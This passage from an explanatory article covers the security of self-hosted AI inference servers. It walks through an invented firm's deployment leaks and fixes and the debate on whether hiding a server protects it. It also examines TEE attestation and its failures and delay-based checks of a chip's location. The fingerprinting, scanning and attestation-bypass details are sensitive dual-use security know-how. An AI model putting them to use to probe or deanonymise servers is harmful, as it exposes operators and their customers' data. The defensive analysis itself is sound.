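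When a check finds an unfamiliar model on an Ollama server, Cornelißen advises first confirming that no colleague installed it. If nobody did, the operator should disconnect the server, then save the model list, the logs and, if possible, the disk before cleaning up. The operator should then replace the credentials from a different machine, revoke the server's key to Ollama's cloud and rebuild the server. Connected systems should also be checked. Rapid7 found models for searching documents on 28% of open Ollama servers and suspects that many of these servers have access to internal files.

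### An invented case

Calloway, a fictional company, sells a service that summarises insurance claims. It adapted an open model, published the result on Hugging Face and runs it with vLLM on H100 GPUs rented from a small cloud provider in Helsinki. Customers connect through a LiteLLM gateway in Frankfurt. Calloway doesn't want competitors to know which cloud provider it uses. An audit finds the following leaks.

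| Leak | Fix | What an observer can still infer |
|---|---|---|
| A public container image contains a key for the Helsinki cloud | Replace the key and rebuild the image | Old copies still link Calloway to that cloud |
| vLLM's port is open to the internet | Accept connections only from the gateway | Search engines may have stored the old reply and address |
| A certificate log lists vllm-helsinki.calloway.example | Use neutral names and a wildcard certificate | The old entry stays public |
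| Headers name the engine and region | Return only approved headers | The gateway's address and hosting network |
| Errors contain an internal server name | Return a general message and a reference number | The prompt length at which requests fail, which may hint at the engine's settings |
| The model's configuration file contains a folder path | Publish a clean version | Earlier downloads keep the path |
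| vLLM downloads customers' images itself | Use a separate download server elsewhere | The download server's address |
| Answers carry a numerical fingerprint | Add noise or limit requests | Possibly the type of GPU, from a patient series of tests |

The key is the first priority because someone could use it to rent machines at Calloway's expense or take over the existing ones. Closing the port is next and takes minutes. The remaining leaks reveal information but give nobody access, so they can wait for a planned update.

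Fingerprinting a chip requires reference answers from the same model. Because Calloway published its weights, anyone can download the model and collect those answers on rented GPUs, and no amount of cleaning prevents this. If Calloway had kept the weights private, an observer would have had no exact copy to test.

Some of the fixes also come too late. Suppose a competitor knows of 20 clouds that Calloway might use, all of which rent out H100s, and considers them equally likely. Identifying the GPU as an H100 doesn't narrow the list. But the competitor then finds the old certificate entry, and only three of the clouds operate in Helsinki. If the competitor thinks there is a 70% chance that the server is still there, the probability is 0.70 / 3, or about 23%, for each of those three clouds and 0.30 / 17, or about 2%, for each of the other 17. An old copy of the container image would identify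 the cloud, at least as of when Calloway made the image.

Calloway could make these old clues misleading by moving to another cloud, but for most firms that would cost far more than the secret is worth. Calloway's customers are also entitled to ask where their claims go. The firm can state in the contract that it processes data in Finland and still leave the cloud's name out of its responses.

### Whether secrecy protects a server

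Many security specialists object that hiding a server is no defence. *How to self host Ollama*, a guide from Localtonet, which sells connections to private servers, warns that "endpoint secrecy is not an authorization strategy". Wiz advises operators to treat any internet-facing server without a login as already compromised.

Data from Vectoral's decoys support this view. According to Lenhard, scanners find an open model server within minutes. Of the requests to the decoys, 6.4% were attempts to exploit or relay traffic through software that the decoys did not run, such as the website program WordPress. People who try every exploit on every address don't need to know which engine a server uses, so hiding its version won't slow them down.

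Other attackers do look first, and secrecy slows them down. Those who asked Wiz's decoys for a model's name were choosing what to do next, and they would have had to guess if the gateway had given no useful reply. Moving a server to an unusual port also makes more work for attackers who do their own scanning. A scanner that sends 10 million probes a second can try one port on all 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses in about seven minutes, but needs about 326 days to try all 65,535 ports. However, Censys already scans every port, and attackers can search its results instead.

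Hiding a server works much better with IPv6. A single ordinary IPv6 network has 2^64 possible addresses, which would take the same scanner more than 58,000 years to try. Guessing a server's random address is about as hard as guessing a good password. But the address is much harder to keep secret than a password, because it may appear in DNS records and in the logs of every machine that connects to the server. Changing the address also means updating every customer's settings.

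Hiding the software version can also give an operator more time to patch. Wiz reports that attackers often start using a flaw in open-source AI software as soon as the fix appears in the public code, sometimes before the flaw has an official number. An operator that hides its version may not be among the first targets, but this helps only if it installs the fix in the meantime. Customers who can't see the version can't check whether the operator has done so.

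Removing headers and version numbers is worthwhile on a server that already has a login and current software, because it takes little work and slows an attacker's preparation. Operators who moved Ollama to port 11436 but left it without a login gained almost no protection, because anyone with a Censys account can find the server and use it.

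## Proving where a model runs by attestation

When an operator removes leaks, it also removes evidence its customers could use to check its promises. If Calloway, the invented insurance-claims firm, applies the fixes that hide its cloud provider, its customers will have little evidence that their claims stay in Finland. Calloway needs a way to prove selected facts about its deployment while keeping the rest private.

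The main technique for proving where a model runs is attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about the code running on it. Attestation is part of confidential computing, which protects data while a program is using it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that methods for computing on encrypted data are not yet practical for AI models, so a model needs the unencrypted prompt to compute an answer. Confidential computing therefore confines the unencrypted prompt to a sealed-off part of a machine.

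### How a client checks a machine

Engineers call the sealed-off part a trusted execution environment (TEE). The hardware keeps the machine's own operating system out of the TEE's memory and turns off debugging tools that could reveal its contents. A customer's program, the client, can check a TEE before sending it anything:

1. The operator publishes the TEE's source code and its measurement, a short code computed from the finished program. Any change to the program gives a different measurement.
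2. When the machine starts, the hardware measures the startup software, the operating system and the program.
3. The program creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private key inside the TEE. The hardware signs a report containing the measurements and the public key.
4. The client checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and compares the measurements with the published ones.
5. If they match, the client encrypts the prompt with the public key, so that only the TEE can read it.

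Google Cloud offers software for this, with one part in the customer's application and another in the inference server.

The published measurement is useful only if it is of a program compiled from the published source code. Otherwise, an operator could add a few lines that copy every prompt, then publish the altered program's measurement. One solution Pattern Labs and Anthropic give is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the source code gets exactly the same program.

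The client also needs to know that the report is new. When the security company Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's private AI service, its attestation reports contained neither a timestamp nor a random number from the client. According to *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), an attacker who broke into a TEE once could have saved its report and keys and reused them indefinitely. If the client sends a fresh random number and the hardware includes it in the signed report, an old report fails the check.

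In its *dstack security update*, Phala, which sells inference on protected hardware, defends a design that doesn't run a fresh check for each session. Phala argues that an attacker would first have to extract a key from a TEE, and that the right response would be to stop accepting the affected measurement. But that response helps only after someone has noticed that the key was stolen.

Protection has to cover the GPU as well as the CPU. NVIDIA's H100 can receive encrypted data and attest to its own state. Engineers can also attach a GPU without these features to a TEE, but data then travels between the two chips unencrypted. A client should therefore check both chips. Phala's update lists a startup check of the GPU's confidential mode as a planned improvement.

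### What a valid report leaves open

A valid report is strong evidence that a genuine chip of a particular type started particular code, but that code may still have flaws. According to Miller, an attacker ran malicious code inside the TEE of another provider, NEAR AI, between November 6 and 8, 2026. NEAR AI had not set a password for the administrative functions of its inference engine, SGLang, and a bug in the company's own proxy let the attacker reach them. A report that covered only the software present at startup would have looked normal throughout the attack.

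An outside reviewer, the app maker teemoon, noted the missing password in August but overlooked the other two flaws that the attacker needed. Miller knows of only one professional audit of this kind of software, a 2025 review of dstack, which both NEAR AI and Phala build on.

Attestation doesn't necessarily identify the model either. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general program that can load many models, so two models can share a measurement. The client then has to check the model separately. *Is private inference real yet?* describes a client that compared the model it had requested from NEAR AI with the one in the attested settings. On May 5, 2026, the comparison revealed that the service had substituted a Qwen model for DeepSeek-V3.1.

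Companies between the customer and the TEE can also undermine the guarantee. Venice, which resells private inference, encrypts prompts all the way to the TEE. But the key for encrypting the answer travels in an ordinary header that Venice's server rewrites on every request, so an insider could substitute another key and read the answers. Miller reports that four volunteer reviews, including his own, had missed this since March.

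A valid report also doesn't establish the country or the building. Phala itself acknowledged this after researchers published TEE.fail, an attack in which someone with physical access to a server attaches a device to its memory. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that the attack takes three minutes and works on the latest TEEs, whereas two attacks from the previous month worked only with an older type of memory. Unmitigated Risk says the device costs $1,000 and can extract attestation keys. Someone with such a key could sign a false report on an unprotected machine anywhere in the world.

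The location of a TEE affects how far a customer can trust its reports, because a physical attack is much harder in a locked data centre run by a large cloud company than in a rented room. For this reason, Flashbots, a research organisation that runs TEEs for the cryptocurrency Ethereum, allows operators to use only clouds it has vetted.

### Phala's unprotected server

Phala's *Private Inference* promises more than an ordinary privacy policy does, including an attestation report for its gateway, a signed receipt for each response and a reference to the attested session with the machine that ran the model. But the server that attackers took over in autumn 2026 was in developer bypass mode, and Miller believes that a properly used TEE would have stopped the theft.

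Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already warned that production traffic was passing through Phala software left in bypass mode. In May, the volunteer checks in *Is private inference real yet?* also found a Phala service on a development version of its operating system that let the operator log in.

A client that accepts only approved production measurements would reject such a machine, because a development system has its own measurement, but a client that checks only for a genuine chip would accept it. The same volunteers found that NEAR AI's gateway had no list of approved programs and accepted any up-to-date TEE of the right type.

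Even a strict check covers only the machine that answers it. Suppose a service has 20 servers, one of which is in bypass mode, and sends each request to one at random. A customer who checks a single server at the start has a 95% chance of finding nothing wrong. If the customer then sends 100 requests without further checks, the chance that at least one reaches the unprotected server is:

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

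The client therefore has to check every machine before sending it a prompt. Signed receipts can reveal a bad server afterwards, but by then the server has already read the prompt. Customers who reach a provider through a router usually can't make the check themselves, because their encrypted connection ends at the router.

Phala lost most of its traffic because of the incident. OpenRouter had been sending it 40 to 75 billion tokens a day and sent nothing after November 11.

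### Tying a machine to a place

A cloud company could establish a TEE's location by signing a statement that the machine is in one of its data centres. But *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Google Cloud's attestation contained no real endorsement of this kind for the Intel and AMD technologies the paper examined. The Proof of Cloud scheme instead relies on witnesses who vouch that a machine belongs to a particular cloud. The customer then has to trust the witnesses and consider whether anyone has moved the machine since they checked it.

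Timed replies could provide evidence of a chip's location without witnesses on site. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. As with any server, the chip can be at most about 100 km away for each millisecond of round-trip delay. The signature proves that the reply came from a holder of that chip's key, so a nearby gateway without the key can't answer in its place.

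Suppose a landmark in Helsinki receives a signed reply from Calloway's machine in 1 millisecond. The machine must be within about 100 km, but this area includes Tallinn, in Estonia. If signing takes another 2 milliseconds and the landmark can't subtract that time reliably, the radius grows to about 300 km, which takes in nearly all of Estonia. The result would still rule out China and the US, but it couldn't prove that Calloway keeps its promise to process data in Finland.

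A relay can't make a distant chip look closer. If someone put a relay beside the landmark and forwarded each random number to a chip in another country, the number and the signed reply would still have to travel the full distance, and the delay would show it. Copying the key would defeat the check, because an ordinary computer near the landmark could then sign the replies while the real chip ran elsewhere.

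Customers would also need proof that the chip answering the landmark is the one processing their prompts. The TEE's report could link the two by including the key that signs the timed replies. When a model runs on several machines, each needs its own check.

*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s. Interest in these checks comes mainly from US efforts to stop AI chip smuggling to China. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require location verification for advanced chips and make chipmakers report possible diversions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. A proposed version of the bill, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would not require the verification to use timing. It would also accept regular inspections, or certification by a US-headquartered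 company that keeps control of the chips.

Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that a House committee approved the bill by voice vote on March 26, 2026. In mid-July, senators were expected to add it to the annual defence bill, although *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) described the defence bill's fate as uncertain. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, argues that timed checks protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. A signed reply doesn't have to contain customer data, but it does tell whoever runs the landmark roughly where the chip is. The act is aimed at exporters and regulators, so a company that buys answers from a model might not see the results of these checks.

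### What the AI companies disclose

Attestation requires an operator to reveal some details it might otherwise hide. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against putting secrets in the TEE's program, because anyone with a copy could extract them. Encryption keeps the model's weights secret instead. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a design in which the TEE receives the decryption key only after attestation succeeds, so the company hosting the machine never sees the weights.

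The operator can choose who reads the code. Under what Pattern Labs and Anthropic call a shared-source arrangement, the model's owner and the cloud company can both inspect it. Customers can inspect it only if the code is open to everyone. For Calloway, open code would reveal that it uses vLLM, and the attestation reports would reveal the type of chip. Neither would identify the cloud by name, but reports from AMD processors can include a number unique to the chip. A competitor who saw the same number in reports from a known customer of the Helsinki cloud could infer that Calloway uses that cloud too.

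Open code helps both auditors and attackers. From NEAR AI's public settings, teemoon could see that a password was missing, and anyone planning an attack could have read the same file.

The Anthropic paper sets out design principles and does not describe how Claude runs. The guarantees it requires from a cloud company cover isolation, attestation and limits on staff access, but not the country of processing. It acknowledges that the limits on staff access can be hard for outsiders to verify. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, which introduced the paper, said the company was still researching and building the technology.

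OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers in November 2026. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the product processes prompts in "attested confidential environments" and that customers can have the security of these environments independently verified. This verification would mean little unless OpenAI gave someone outside the company the expected measurements and the code behind them. The product is in alpha and has no date for general release. *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (凤凰网, 2026) adds that OpenAI has not announced a price.

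OpenAI's white paper describes a companion system, Private Safety Processing, which checks for misuse. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), this system sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the prompts or answers behind it. Customers can keep the data on their own infrastructure or let OpenAI store it under keys that they control. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI employee Tetali argues that attestation and related tools can guarantee how a company accesses and processes data. Customers could use such a guarantee to check a promise of zero data retention (ZDR), but not to find out which country the machine is in.

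Anthropic took a different approach to misuse. In August, it required business customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to accept 30 days of data retention. EFS, a scheme it announced in September, stores the data in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's keys. 凤凰网 reports that automated warnings go straight to the customer and that Anthropic's staff don't need to read the data. Customers who choose the storage account would know where this copy is stored, but not where Claude processed the original request.

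Apple, Google and Meta already run private AI services, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. Their users still have to trust the chip makers, the companies that carry the traffic and the systems that look for abuse. *OpenPcc* (2026) criticises Apple's and Google's systems for depending on proprietary hardware and closed software, which prevents other companies from adopting them.

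### Contracts, attestation and leaks compared

A data-residency promise is a commitment to process or store data in a particular place. It can cover matters that attestation leaves open, such as the country, the location of backups and the use of subcontractors. If the provider breaks a contractual promise, the customer may be able to claim compensation, but breaches are hard to detect because the contract itself produces no technical evidence.

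| Method | What it can establish | Who has to cooperate | Main costs | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | A duty to use a certain country, with remedies | The provider | Negotiation and audits | Breaches can go unnoticed |
| Attestation | The code and chip type on each machine checked | The provider and chip maker | Suitable hardware, code review and client software | Stolen keys, flawed code and unchecked machines |
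| Timed chip replies | A maximum distance from a landmark | The provider, chip maker and landmark operator | A network of trusted servers | Copied keys and areas that cross borders |
| Inference from leaks | Sometimes the operator, network, region, engine or chip | Nobody | From one free lookup to thousands of prompts | Missing, old or forged clues |

Novita's routing error, which sent some customers' requests to MiniMax's official service, shows how these methods differ. A contract that named Novita as the only processor would have given customers grounds for a complaint, but they would probably have learned of the error only from Novita's announcement. An investigator might have noticed MiniMax's identifiers or error messages in the answers, if Novita passed them on. With attestation, the client would have encrypted each prompt for a particular TEE at Novita, so MiniMax's service could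 not have decrypted it and the request would have failed.

Attestation would have prevented that error, but it would not have shown which country Novita's machine was in. A customer legally required to keep data in Finland would still want the contract to name the country, and could use delay measurements to catch a provider whose machines were on another continent.
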